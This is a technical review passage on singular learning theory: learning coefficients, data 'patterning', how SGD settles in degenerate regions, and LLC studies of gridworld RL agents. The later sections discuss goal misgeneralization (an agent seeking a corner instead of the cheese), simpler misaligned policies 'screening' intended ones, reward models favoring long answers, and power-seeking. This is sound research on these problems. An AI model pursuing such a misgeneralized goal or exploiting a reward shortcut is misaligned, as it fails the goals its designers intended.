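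Architecture and training settings strongly affected the outcome. One-layer networks never learned Nested, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay made Equal-Count more common in one- and three-layer networks but made Nested more common in two-layer ones. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the settings. This fits the idea that λ measures complexity relative to an architecture, but they didn't measure λ. Weight decay could also have changed the outcome directly by limiting the size of the weights.

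### How a training example affects λ

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the bracket task for a stronger test. If λ influences which rule a network learns, changing the λ of one rule should change how often networks learn it. The LLC at a solution depends on the training data, so they looked for changes to the data that would raise the LLC for one rule more than for the other. They use "patterning" to mean choosing training data to produce a desired internal structure.

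They first estimated how each training string $x$ affects a solution. As in an LLC estimate, they sampled weight settings near the trained network. For each sample they computed the overall loss $L(\theta)$ and the loss $\ell_x(\theta)$ on the single string. The susceptibility is

$$\chi_x = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,L(\theta),\;\ell_x(\theta)-L(\theta)\,\big].$$

Giving $x$ more weight in the data moves the samples toward settings where the loss on $x$ is low compared with the overall loss. If the overall loss tends to be high at those settings, $\chi_x$ is positive, and Wang and Murfet take this to mean that extra copies of $x$ would raise the LLC. To favor Nested, the data should then contain more strings for which the gap

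$$\chi_x^{\text{Equal-Count}} - \chi_x^{\text{Nested}}$$

is large, and to favor Equal-Count, more strings for which it is very negative. The gap is the exact solution to first order only if the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large, but it gives a practical starting point.

Wang and Murfet took 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained and measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings. For Nested, they averaged over the three networks with the highest scores on the excluded strings, between 0.911 and 0.915. For Equal-Count, they used the three with the lowest scores, 0.111, 0.001 and 0.000. They needed the excluded strings to decide which network followed which rule, so this method can't find an unknown goal from training data alone.

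False strings that were "almost nested" had high susceptibility in the Nested networks. These strings, such as `(())))`, would be correctly nested without two extra closing brackets at the end. False strings that were "almost equal", such as `)))(`, had high susceptibility in the Equal-Count networks. Their counts of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of the string.

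Wang and Murfet used these patterns to build two new training sets from the original, which had 100,000 true and 100,000 false strings. For the Almost Nested set, they replaced 36,600 false strings with two copies each of 18,300 new almost nested ones, a type that makes up only about one in 200 random strings. For the Almost Equal set, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. Both rules still classified every string in both sets correctly.

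### Retraining on the changed data

They first estimated the LLCs of 15 existing three-layer networks on each training set, then trained 100 new networks on each set, using ten sets of starting weights and ten orderings of the data. They plot the LLC estimates without giving numbers, so the table describes changes from the original data in words.

| Training set | LLC of Equal-Count networks | LLC of Nested networks | Mean score of 100 new networks |
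|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | hardly changed | much higher | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | slightly lower | much lower | 0.497 |

On the original data, most networks learned Equal-Count and a minority learned Nested. On the Almost Nested set, which Wang and Murfet chose to change λ, the LLC rose only for Nested, as predicted. Both rules fit this data equally well, but all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, also as predicted. This is the clearest success for λ in any of these experiments.

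The result on the Almost Equal set is more mixed. Wang and Murfet designed the set to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but it lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered Nested's by far more. The difference in LLC therefore still shifted in favor of Nested. More networks learned Nested, but about half still did not learn it.

They attribute the surprise to the size of the change in the data, since susceptibilities describe only very small changes. The definition of susceptibility may also contribute, because it tracks the average of the original loss, whereas the LLC on a new dataset uses the new loss. For example, suppose the loss on some string is always half the overall loss. Adding weight to that string lets the samples spread out, so the original loss rises and the susceptibility is positive. But the new loss is a smaller multiple of the old one, so λ is unchanged.

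The optimizer settings can't easily explain the shifts, because Wang and Murfet compared networks that differed in their training data. The settings could well explain the starting point of 0.310, since depth and weight decay had large effects in the original 270 networks. Wang and Murfet don't claim to have predicted that number. They argue from how the LLCs changed, and they don't test whether most networks learned the rule with the lower λ on the original data.

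### Posterior odds and learning speed

The proportions are hard to reconcile with training that samples from the posterior. With 200,000 examples, a change of 1 in the difference between two learning coefficients multiplies the posterior odds by 200,000. If we treat the mean scores as rough shares of Nested networks, the Almost Equal set only doubled the odds of learning Nested, and a change of about 0.06 in the difference would double them in a posterior. If the true change was larger, either SGD responded much more weakly than the posterior would, or constant-order terms canceled most of the effect.

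It's also unclear how close the estimates are to λ. Wang and Murfet used $n\beta = 100$ and a strong tether of $\gamma = 500$, so a direction needs a curvature of about 5 to contribute even half its full amount to the estimate. The argument also holds only if the two rules have equal loss, and rules with equal accuracy can still differ in confidence, and therefore in loss. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.0001 in average loss changes the log odds by 20, as much as a difference of 1.6 in λ.

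Differences in learning speed could also explain both shifts. An almost nested string breaks the nesting rule only at its last two brackets, so a network that looks for violations has little evidence for rejecting it. When such strings make up over a third of the false examples, gradient descent strongly favors counting. In an almost equal string, the closing brackets so far often outnumber the opening ones at many positions, so the string is easy to reject by checking the nesting, while the total counts differ by the smallest possible amount. Adding these strings should therefore help networks learn Nested. This explanation correctly predicts the direction of the shift for both training sets without using λ.

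A control experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could choose strings by how quickly networks learn to reject them under each rule, look for sets where this measure and the LLC predict opposite outcomes, and see which prediction matches the retrained networks. Wang and Murfet say their reasoning assumes that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favors, which they regard as a hypothesis with some support. Their retraining results add to that support, but would also be expected if harder strings merely slow down the learning of one rule.

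The experiment shows that training examples on which two rules agree can still affect which rule a network learns. If the same holds in the maze, a designer might discourage the corner policy by selecting different mazes, even if all of them have cheese in the corner. To find out which mazes to select, the designer would first need trained networks that follow each policy and some way of telling them apart.

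### Patterning with targets other than λ

Wang and Murfet also applied patterning to a language model with 3 million parameters, targeting the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. They trained four networks under each of four weightings of the text. When they gave no weight to the word fragments most closely tied to the circuit, it barely formed. When they doubled or quadrupled the weight of those fragments, it formed sooner. These networks differed in loss, so the experiment did not test a choice between equally good solutions.

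In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) scaled the method up to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score a chatbot's answers to train it, and they tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues measured how each training pair affected the losses on three groups of test questions, reweighted the pairs and retrained. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent (averaged over five seeds) on questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent where the better answer did. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

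Elaborate style predicted the preferred answer in the reward model's training data, which gave its shortcut an advantage that the corner policy lacks. Wang and colleagues also targeted the test losses directly and didn't use λ in the calculation. Their result is good evidence that susceptibilities can guide changes to training data in a large model, but the experiment didn't test whether training favors the solution with the lower λ.

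## How degenerate regions hold or attract noisy gradient descent

The Bayesian posterior covers all of parameter space, but a training run follows a single path from its initial weights. That path may never reach a degenerate solution, even one that holds most of the posterior probability. A theory of training therefore has to explain how degeneracy affects a point moving through parameter space in small, noisy steps.

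### Gradients shrink in degenerate directions

Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, treats the loss as the parameter-function map followed by a measure $\ell$ of how far the function $f_\theta$ is from the target. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla L(\theta) = J(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(f_\theta),$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. If a step in direction $v$ leaves the outputs unchanged, then $Jv = 0$ and the loss has no slope in that direction, however badly the network fits. If the outputs barely change, the slope is usually tiny.

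A first-layer ReLU neuron that never activates on the training data is an extreme case. Its weights receive no gradient, so plain gradient descent never changes them and the neuron stays inactive on that data.

Gradient descent can escape the area near a degenerate point, but slowly. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a product of weights that should equal 1, and all the weights start at 0.01. With two weights, gradient descent takes about 5 units of time to get close to the target. With three, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, and gradient descent takes about 100 units. If the weights start at 0.0001, it takes about 9 units with two weights and 10,000 with three.

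The two-weight case is a small deep linear network, and Levine proposes starting with such networks to connect Bayesian theory with gradient descent. The open problem is whether a suitable version of the learning coefficient $\lambda$ increases in steps as the loss decreases in steps.

This argument explains why training is slow to leave degenerate regions, including bad ones, but not why it would favor one of two policies that both fit the training mazes perfectly. The gradient at a minimum of the loss is zero in every direction, curved or flat, so descent without noise would stay at whichever policy it reached. Degeneracy can affect the choice between the two policies at that stage only if noise keeps the weights moving.

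### Drift along a smooth set of solutions

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) studies this motion for solutions that form a smooth curve or surface. It assumes that the loss curves upward in the same number of directions at every point of the set. Noise makes the weights jitter across the valley, and the steep sides push them back. Where the curvature changes along the valley, these pushes don't quite cancel, so the weights drift slowly along the floor.

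With step size $\eta$, this drift becomes noticeable after about $1/\eta^2$ steps, while jumping to a different basin generally takes at least on the order of $e^{1/\eta}$ steps. Ignoring constants, for $\eta = 0.01$ these are 10,000 steps and about $10^{43}$ steps.

The direction of the drift depends on the kind of noise. If the noise is isotropic (equally strong in all directions), the drift lowers the product of the nonzero curvatures. This is the product in the ellipsoid formula, so the weights drift toward parts of the valley with more volume. If the noise comes from small random errors added to the training labels at each step, the drift lowers the sum of the curvatures instead.

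Isotropic noise and label noise can favor different parts of the same valley. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 1 in one part and 0.1 and 5 in another. Isotropic noise favors the second part because its curvatures have the smaller product (0.5 against 1), while label noise favors the first because its curvatures have the smaller sum (2 against 5.1).

Since the number of curved directions is constant, every solution in such a valley has the same $\lambda$. The drift therefore comes from differences in curvature, which affect only the constant-order terms of the free energy.

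The drift can still change what a network learns. Li, Wang and Arora prove this for a linear rule that uses only $\kappa$ of $d$ inputs, in a model where each coefficient is a difference of two squares. Starting from large weights, gradient descent without noise needs on the order of $d$ examples to learn the rule, while SGD with label noise needs on the order of $\kappa \log d$. With 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is about 10,000 examples versus 92, again ignoring constants.

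### Drift toward more singular solutions

In a neural network, the number of flat directions can change from one solution to the next. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, allows for this. His model of training is

$$dX_t = -\beta\,\nabla V(X_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB_t,$$

where $V$ is the training loss, with lowest value zero, and $B_t$ is isotropic random motion. The loss must be analytic, the weights start at zero loss, and $\beta$, which plays the role of $1/\eta$, is very large. The process then stays close to the set of zero-loss solutions, and Larsson asks how it moves along that set.

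The loss $V = x^4y^2$, with two weights $x$ and $y$, is zero on both axes. Near a typical point of the $x$-axis the loss grows like $y^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Near the $y$-axis it grows like $x^4$, so $\lambda = 1/4$.

If the process starts on the $x$-axis, the valley around it has a width proportional to $1/x^2$, which increases toward the crossing. Random motion spends more time where there is more room, and the result is a pull toward the crossing:

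$$dx \approx -\frac{2}{x}\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB.$$

The pull becomes infinitely strong at $x = 0$. From $x = 1$, the process reaches the crossing in half a unit of time on average. Without the pull, it would also get there eventually, but the average time would be infinite. The process then moves along the $y$-axis and never returns to the $x$-axis.

For the cross-shaped loss $x^2y^2$, where only the multiplicity sets the crossing apart, the process heads for the crossing and stops there.

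Larsson divides the zero-loss set into strata, each made up of points with the same $\lambda$ and multiplicity. A lower $\lambda$ corresponds to a zero-loss set of larger local dimension. Within the region he studies, the process can leave a stratum only by reaching a more singular one. It should therefore end in the most singular stratum it can reach by moving continuously through zero-loss solutions.

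Larsson proves that the energy functionals characterizing the motion on each stratum converge. He has not proved that the process itself converges, or that the motions on different strata join into a single process. He adds that weight decay would also pull the motion along each stratum toward smaller weights, without changing the rest of the result.

This limit differs from the posterior because Larsson's process can reach only solutions connected to its starting point, while the posterior favors the most degenerate solutions anywhere. If a continuous path of policies that all perform perfectly in training connected "go to the cheese" to "go to the corner", noise could carry an agent from one to the other without changing its training reward. Nobody has established that such a path exists for realistic agents, or which of the two policies would have the lower $\lambda$.

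### Escape over a barrier

Two solutions may instead lie in separate wells, with higher loss on every path between them. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long noise takes to carry the weights from one well to the other. Their model is

$$dX_t = -\nabla L(X_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dB_t,$$

where the temperature $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the noise. As an approximation to SGD, $\varepsilon$ is half the step size times the variance of the gradient noise.

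They assume an analytic loss on a bounded, periodic parameter space with exactly two connected sets of zero-loss solutions. Every lowest path between the two sets must pass through a single saddle of height $h$, where the loss curves downward in one direction and upward in all the others. For a starting well with learning coefficient $\lambda$ and multiplicity $m$, the average time $T$ to reach the other well then satisfies

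$$\log T = \frac{h}{\varepsilon} + \Big(\lambda - \frac{d}{2}\Big)\log\varepsilon + (m-1)\log\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \text{constant},$$

up to an error that vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

Since $\log\varepsilon$ is negative, a lower $\lambda$ means a longer stay. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and equal barrier height, lowering $\lambda$ by 2 multiplies the average stay by $0.01^{-2}$, or 10,000, ignoring constants. Raising $m$ from 1 to 2 multiplies it by only 4.6.

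The barrier height can easily matter more than $\lambda$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, raising the barrier by 0.09 has about the same effect as lowering $\lambda$ by 2, and at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ an increase of 0.014 is enough. The two wells in the theorem have equal barriers because they share one saddle and both have zero loss, but the barriers in a network with many wells need not be equal.

The earlier example with a line and a point, $x^2\big((x-1)^2+y^2\big)$, illustrates how escape times relate to the posterior. The saddle lies halfway between the two solutions at height 1/16. If reflecting walls replace the periodic space, the same calculation gives average stays of about

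$$\text{point: } 2.2\,e^{h/\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{line: } \frac{2.2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\,e^{h/\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these times are about 1,150 and 11,400 units. The stay on the line is about ten times as long, which matches the posterior odds of 10 to 1 at 100 examples. A process that crosses between the wells many times therefore divides its time between them in the same proportions as the posterior.

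The assumption about the saddle is hard to satisfy in a neural network, where saddles usually have flat directions too, such as those from rescaling layers. Taken literally, the formula predicts absurdly long stays. For an MNIST network with 1.9 million weights and $\lambda$ near 1,000, the second term alone would multiply the stay by about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Flat directions at the saddle would widen the passage and could cancel much of that factor. Comparisons between two wells should be more reliable, because trips in either direction use the same passage and its width cancels from the ratio of the stays.

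Moving from one well to another does not necessarily change a network's behavior. Wang and Zhu point out that separate wells can represent the same model, as when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. One has to compare the predictions or internal representations in each well before interpreting an escape time as the lifetime of a learned goal.

### Noise that depends on position

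Larsson's analysis and Wang and Zhu's both assume that noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction. SGD's noise comes from differences between the examples' gradients, so it changes as the weights move. If a network fits every example exactly under squared loss, each example's gradient is zero and the noise disappears. Ordinary SGD would then stay at that solution, whatever the solution's $\lambda$ and however low the barrier around it, unless label noise or another disturbance moved it.

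*Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) finds that under squared loss, the strength of SGD's noise is proportional to the loss. The rate at which SGD escapes a minimum with nonzero loss therefore depends on the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum, whereas with isotropic noise it depends on the difference. For example, a climb from 0.01 to 0.11 and one from 0.5 to 0.6 both raise the loss by 0.1, but the ratios are 11 and 1.2, so SGD would escape the second minimum much more readily.

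*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) compared escape rates in a model with two weights, using 100 runs of each method. Noise that grew with the loss could reproduce SGD's success rate, but the Langevin model could not. All the methods escaped more slowly from a flatter version of the minimum. This supports the idea that flat regions hold training longer, but gives little reason to trust the exact escape times from a Langevin formula.

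Noise that varies with position can also attract training to degenerate regions. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) study subsets of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it enters them, whichever examples it draws. If all of a neuron's weights are zero and its activation function outputs zero at zero, no example produces a gradient that changes those weights. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like one with fewer neurons.

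Close to such a set, the gradient and the noise both shrink in proportion to the distance $z$ from it. In one dimension this gives

$$dz = \mu z\,dt + \zeta z\,dB,$$

where $\mu$ is positive if the loss pushes the weights away. The logarithm of $z$ drifts at the rate $\mu - \zeta^2/2$, so sufficiently strong noise brings the weights back even when the gradient points outward.

For example, suppose each step multiplies the distance by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so after 100 steps the distance in a typical run has shrunk to about half a percent of its starting value, even though the average factor per step is 1.05.

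Chen, Kunin and colleagues prove that this attraction can hold weights at a saddle or even a local maximum of the loss. The attraction strengthens with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. They also find vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks, as the theory predicts.

The resulting redundancy is also a source of degeneracy, so this bias often agrees with a preference for low $\lambda$. But the causes differ. The posterior increasingly penalizes a region with higher loss as data accumulate, while collapse can keep SGD there. A high learning rate might therefore work against a policy that needs more distinct neurons than another, even when that policy earns slightly more reward.

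### Step size, starting point and time

Continuous-time models also leave out the effect of finite steps. In a direction with curvature $h_i$, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h_i$. If $h_i$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the distance grows and the weights leave the minimum, even if a high barrier would keep a continuous process there. With a step size of 0.1, this happens at any curvature above 20. A solution can therefore have a low $\lambda$ and still be too sharply curved in one direction for the optimizer to settle there.

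The starting weights may determine the outcome long before noise can reverse it. In the example with a line and a point, training that starts at $y = 0$ with $x$ between 1/2 and 1 follows the gradient to the point, although the posterior favors the line. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it stays near the point for an average of 1,150 units of time. If departures occur at a constant rate, a run of 100 units has about an 8 percent chance of leaving.

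Weakening the noise to $\varepsilon = 0.001$ raises the line's advantage in posterior weight to about 31 to 1, but it also raises the average stay at the point to $3 \times 10^{27}$ time units. The formula is most accurate at low temperature, where the transitions it describes are least likely to happen during training. Wang and Zhu note that the average time alone does not give the probability of a transition within a training run of fixed length.

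### A posterior corrected for accessibility

*Almost Bayesian* tries to account for how hard a solution is to reach. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material whose local geometry is described by the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Under its assumptions, SGD settles into an adjusted version of the posterior. The adjustment in each region depends on $\lambda$ and on the spectral dimension $d_s$, which describes how quickly SGD spreads through the region.

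The model predicts that the distance the weights travel grows with time as

$$R(t) \propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)}, \qquad d_s \le \lambda.$$

Ordinary random motion would give an exponent of 1/2. For a small language model trained further on its original data, the fitted exponent was 0.33, so a thousandfold increase in time would multiply the distance by about 10 instead of 32. For three image classifiers, the exponent was 0.004 or less, so the weights had almost stopped moving.

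These fits are weaker evidence for the role of $\lambda$ than they appear. The paper calculates $d_s$ from the fitted exponent and the estimated $\lambda$, so $d_s \le \lambda$ holds whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, as it would be for any slow process. The paper also reports a strong correlation between the average learning coefficient and the total distance traveled by MNIST networks, which is more informative.

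The paper also compares SGD with the posterior directly. It trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescents of points, approximated the posterior with Langevin sampling, and grouped the solutions into clusters. One cluster held a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior samples. After the correction for accessibility, the two distributions almost coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But the correction has an adjustable length scale, which the paper chose by checking how well the predicted SGD distribution matched the observed one. A stronger test would fix that scale on one task and use it to predict how often SGD finds each solution on another.

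## Regret and complexity in agents trained by reinforcement learning

The original free energy formula compares networks that predict data. The mouse in the maze learns from reward instead, and its training data change as its policy changes. Elliott and colleagues extend the formula to this case and test it on agents in a simplified version of the cheese environment. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), studies how these agents' networks develop.

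### From reward to a posterior

A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of one episode, from the starting state through every observation and action. Its return $r(\tau)$ is the total reward, with later rewards discounted. If $R(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy with weights $\theta$, its regret is

$$G(\theta) = R_{\max} - R(\theta),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest achievable expected return. Regret takes the place of the loss, and an optimal policy has zero regret.

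A posterior also needs a likelihood, which reward does not supply. Elliott and colleagues borrow a principle from control theory that treats a cost as minus the logarithm of a probability. Let $g(\tau)$ be the amount by which an episode's return falls short of the best expected return from the same starting state. The episode then has likelihood $e^{-g(\tau)}$, and after $n$ episodes the posterior is

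$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nG_n(\theta)},$$

where $G_n(\theta)$ estimates the regret of $\theta$ from the recorded episodes.

Those episodes usually come from earlier policies, and the estimate has to correct for this. If the policy with weights $\theta_i$ produced episode $\tau_i$, an importance weight scales that episode by how much more likely the candidate policy would have been to produce it:

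$$G_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{t-1})}{\pi_{\theta_i}(a_t \mid o_{t-1})}\right] g(\tau_i).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{t-1})$ is the probability of action $a_t$ after observation $o_{t-1}$. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. If the old policy gave each of ten actions a probability of 0.5 and the candidate gives each 0.9, that episode gets a weight of about 357.

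Under conditions discussed below, the free energy of a region around a minimum $\theta^*$ of the regret is

$$F_n(U) = nG_n(\theta^*) + \lambda\log n + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ now describes how fast the volume of weights with nearly minimal regret shrinks. A simpler policy with extra regret $\Delta G$ keeps more posterior weight than a better policy as long as

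$$\Delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\Delta G.$$

This comparison has a weakness that the original formula lacks, because rewards have no natural scale. When a network predicts data, the loss is a log-probability, which fixes its scale. If a designer doubles every reward, the optimal behavior stays the same, but the posterior changes as if the agent had seen twice as many episodes.

### Why no episode may beat the optimum

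The proof assumes that $g(\tau)$ is never negative for any trajectory that some policy could produce, which means that no episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. The assumption holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, because some policy could repeat any successful episode every time. The assumption fails in many environments that involve chance. If a free slot machine pays 10 on one pull in ten, the best expected return from a single pull is 1, and a winning pull returns 9 more than that.

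If no episode can beat the optimum, an optimal policy must have zero regret in every episode, not just on average, so its estimated regret has no noise. This assumption is why each episode is compared with the best return from its own starting state. A mouse that starts next to the cheese earns more than the average best return, so comparing every episode with that average would violate the assumption. Elliott and colleagues published the theory in January 2026 and revised it in November, after Edmund Lau found an error in the original form of the assumption.

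The gridworld is deterministic, but the theorem still does not cover the agents. Their network uses ReLU, which is not analytic. It also gives every move a nonzero probability, so it can approach an optimal policy but never reach one exactly. The experiments therefore test whether the theory is useful in cases the theorem does not cover.

### A mouse that learns in stages

The grid is 13 by 13 cells with walls around the edge, which leaves 121 open cells and 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese. A mouse that reaches the cheese in $T$ moves earns $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.98$, reaching it in ten moves earns about 0.83. In a share $\alpha$ of the episodes, the cheese is equally likely to be in any open cell, and in the rest it is always in the top-left corner.

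Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network of about 197,000 weights with REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. They trained it on a grid small enough that they could calculate the regret of every policy exactly.

The agents typically stayed with one policy for a long time and then switched quickly to a better one. For their main LLC estimates, Elliott and colleagues used 25 runs at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$. They chose these settings because most runs with them went through three phases, as 23 of the 25 did.

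| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each transition the regret dropped and the estimated LLC rose, as the theory predicts. The relation between the two differed significantly from a straight line, so the LLC was not just a rescaled copy of the regret. The overall size of the weights grew steadily throughout training, so it doesn't explain the transitions.

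In the follow-up, Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC for separate layers and found that the last two account for most of it in phase 1. The policy doesn't depend on its input in that phase, so changes to the layers that process the image hardly matter. In phase 2 the mouse starts to use the position of the cheese, and the convolutional layers account for most of the LLC. As in the polygon network, one change both improves performance and constrains more weights, so any method that learned these skills in this order would show a rising LLC.

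Elliott and colleagues also tried twelve combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, with 14 or 15 runs of each, and found that some runs skip a phase. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ or 0.7, they never detected phase 2, and agents went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. At $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, only some runs skipped phase 2. This is consistent with the theory, in which a policy that never has the lowest free energy never dominates the posterior.

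The timing of the move from phase 1 to phase 2 fits the theory less well. A linear formula in $\alpha$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ matched the timing to within about 9 percent. Elliott and colleagues expected a larger $\alpha$ to give the agent more reason to leave phase 1, but their formula has the move happening about 200 training steps later when $\alpha$ rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

In every run, the LLC fell gradually during phase 3 while the policy barely changed. In ten runs that the follow-up examined, it fell almost without interruption. The sum of the curvatures also tended to fall, but less consistently. Both results suggest that training continues to simplify the network after its behavior has settled, much like the drift along a valley of equally good solutions.

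### How wide a region the estimates cover

The estimator multiplies the average extra regret of randomly perturbed networks by $n\beta$, which Elliott and colleagues set to 1,000. An estimate of 329 therefore means the perturbed networks averaged 0.33 more regret than the trained one.

The phase 2 policy finds the cheese only if the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right. When the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell, this policy misses it in 71 percent of episodes. For comparison, we calculate that its regret is about 0.37 with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$.

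The networks that the sampler visited around a cheese-seeking agent were thus, on average, almost as bad as a corner-seeking one. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes a region where regret is nearly minimal, but the sampler covered a much wider region. The estimates do show that random changes to the weights hurt the later policies more than the earlier ones, but they could differ a lot from the true values of $\lambda$. Because regret can't exceed 1, no estimate with this setting can exceed 1,000.

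Training eventually leaves the corner-seeking policy, so in phase 2 the network may also have been at a saddle point, where the learning coefficient is not defined.

### Can a simpler policy screen off the intended one?

Elliott and colleagues draw a warning for AI safety from the inequality. They argue that an agent may fall short of the optimum because a simpler policy with a different goal "screens" the optimal one, meaning that it has lower free energy at the amount of data available. They contrast this with the common view that training gradually refines a policy, so that such an agent just needs more training or a better optimizer. Safety guarantees often assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy. But if the optimal policy is much more complex than a misaligned one, the posterior can put more probability on the misaligned policy even though it earns less reward.

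They say goal misgeneralization is arguably an example. In one of their runs, if training had stopped at step 2,000, the agent would have headed for the corner, although the designer might have wanted it to seek the cheese. They apply similar reasoning to reward models that prefer long answers and to power-seeking.

We can put their estimates into the inequality. The difference between the last two phases is $\Delta\lambda = 328.7 - 126.2 = 202.5$. With a million episodes, $n/\log n$ is about 72,400, so the posterior prefers the simpler policy if its extra regret is below

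$$\frac{202.5}{72{,}400} \approx 0.0028.$$

This is only an illustration, because it treats the rough estimates as exact, drops the constant-order terms, and equates one unit of reward with one unit of log-probability.

The same calculation raises doubts about the example of the agent stopped at step 2,000. With an extra regret of 0.37, the inequality stops favoring the corner policy at about 4,600 episodes. Each training step used 9,600 simulated mazes in parallel, so the posterior should have switched to the cheese policy within the first step. But the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million mazes.

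Better estimates of $\lambda$ could not close this gap. With 19 million episodes, $\Delta\lambda$ would have to be about 430,000, but the learning coefficient of a network is at most half its number of weights, or about 99,000 for a network with 197,000 weights. The posterior could match the delay only if each episode counted about 4,000 times less than it does in the formula. The theory allows such a factor, since rewards have no natural scale, but does not predict it. Elliott and colleagues say that the relation between the posterior and SGD is still an open problem, and they use the theory only for qualitative predictions.

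Learning speed offers a simpler explanation for the delay. A mouse that almost never moves down or right almost never finds cheese in those directions, so it gets very little reward for such moves and learns them slowly, even though more than 40 percent of episodes require them.

### Twenty positions that change the outcome

An experiment in the follow-up supports this explanation. Elliott and colleagues measured susceptibilities as in the bracket task, but for starting positions instead of strings. A high value means giving a position more weight would raise the LLC. In phase 1, most positions from which the mouse could not reach the cheese had values near zero. The exceptions formed two small groups. In one, the mouse started in the top row, with the cheese just below the top-left corner. The other was the mirror image, with the mouse in the left column and the cheese just to the right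 of the corner.

In these cases, a mouse that moves only up and left ends up next to the cheese, so one stray step earns the reward. Elliott and colleagues removed both groups from training, about 20 positions out of 14,520. By the end of training, 67 percent of agents had reached phase 3, compared with 91 percent in ordinary training. Removing the corresponding positions at the opposite corner made no significant difference, and 89 percent of agents reached phase 3.

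Twenty positions make up less than a thousandth of the training episodes, so removing them hardly changes the regret of either policy, and it probably doesn't change $\lambda$ much either. The positions seem to matter because they help training move from one policy to the next, which a comparison of free energies leaves out. Still, the susceptibilities drew attention to these positions, so the local geometry contained useful information about the path that training took.

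Elliott and colleagues also tested whether heading for the corner leaves a lasting trace in agents that later seek the cheese. In the settings they used, 79 of 104 agents passed through phase 2 and the rest skipped it. At the end of training, the agents that had visited phase 2 had more distinctive susceptibilities for positions in which the cheese was above and to the left of the mouse, where heading for the corner already works. But those agents had usually entered phase 3 later, and the difference was no longer significant when Elliott and colleagues compared all the agents 6,000 steps after they entered phase 3. So they found no clear remnant of the earlier goal, although susceptibilities may not detect every kind of remnant.

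They also informally tried patterning, the method that had shifted which bracket rule networks learned. They changed the distribution of starting positions to influence how phase 3 develops, but the results were not clear enough to pursue.

### When both goals are optimal

The screening argument applies when the simpler policy earns less reward, a difference that enough data would reveal. When $\alpha = 0$, the cheese is always in the corner and both policies have zero regret. This is the harder case of goal misgeneralization.

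The LLC estimates from $\alpha = 0.6$ do not settle which policy the posterior favors at $\alpha = 0$. The set of optimal weights is the same for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, but it grows at $\alpha = 0$ because any policy that quickly reaches the corner when the cheese is there is then optimal, whatever it does when the cheese is elsewhere. Weights that matter only in those other cases become free to vary, which can lower $\lambda$ by a different amount for each policy.

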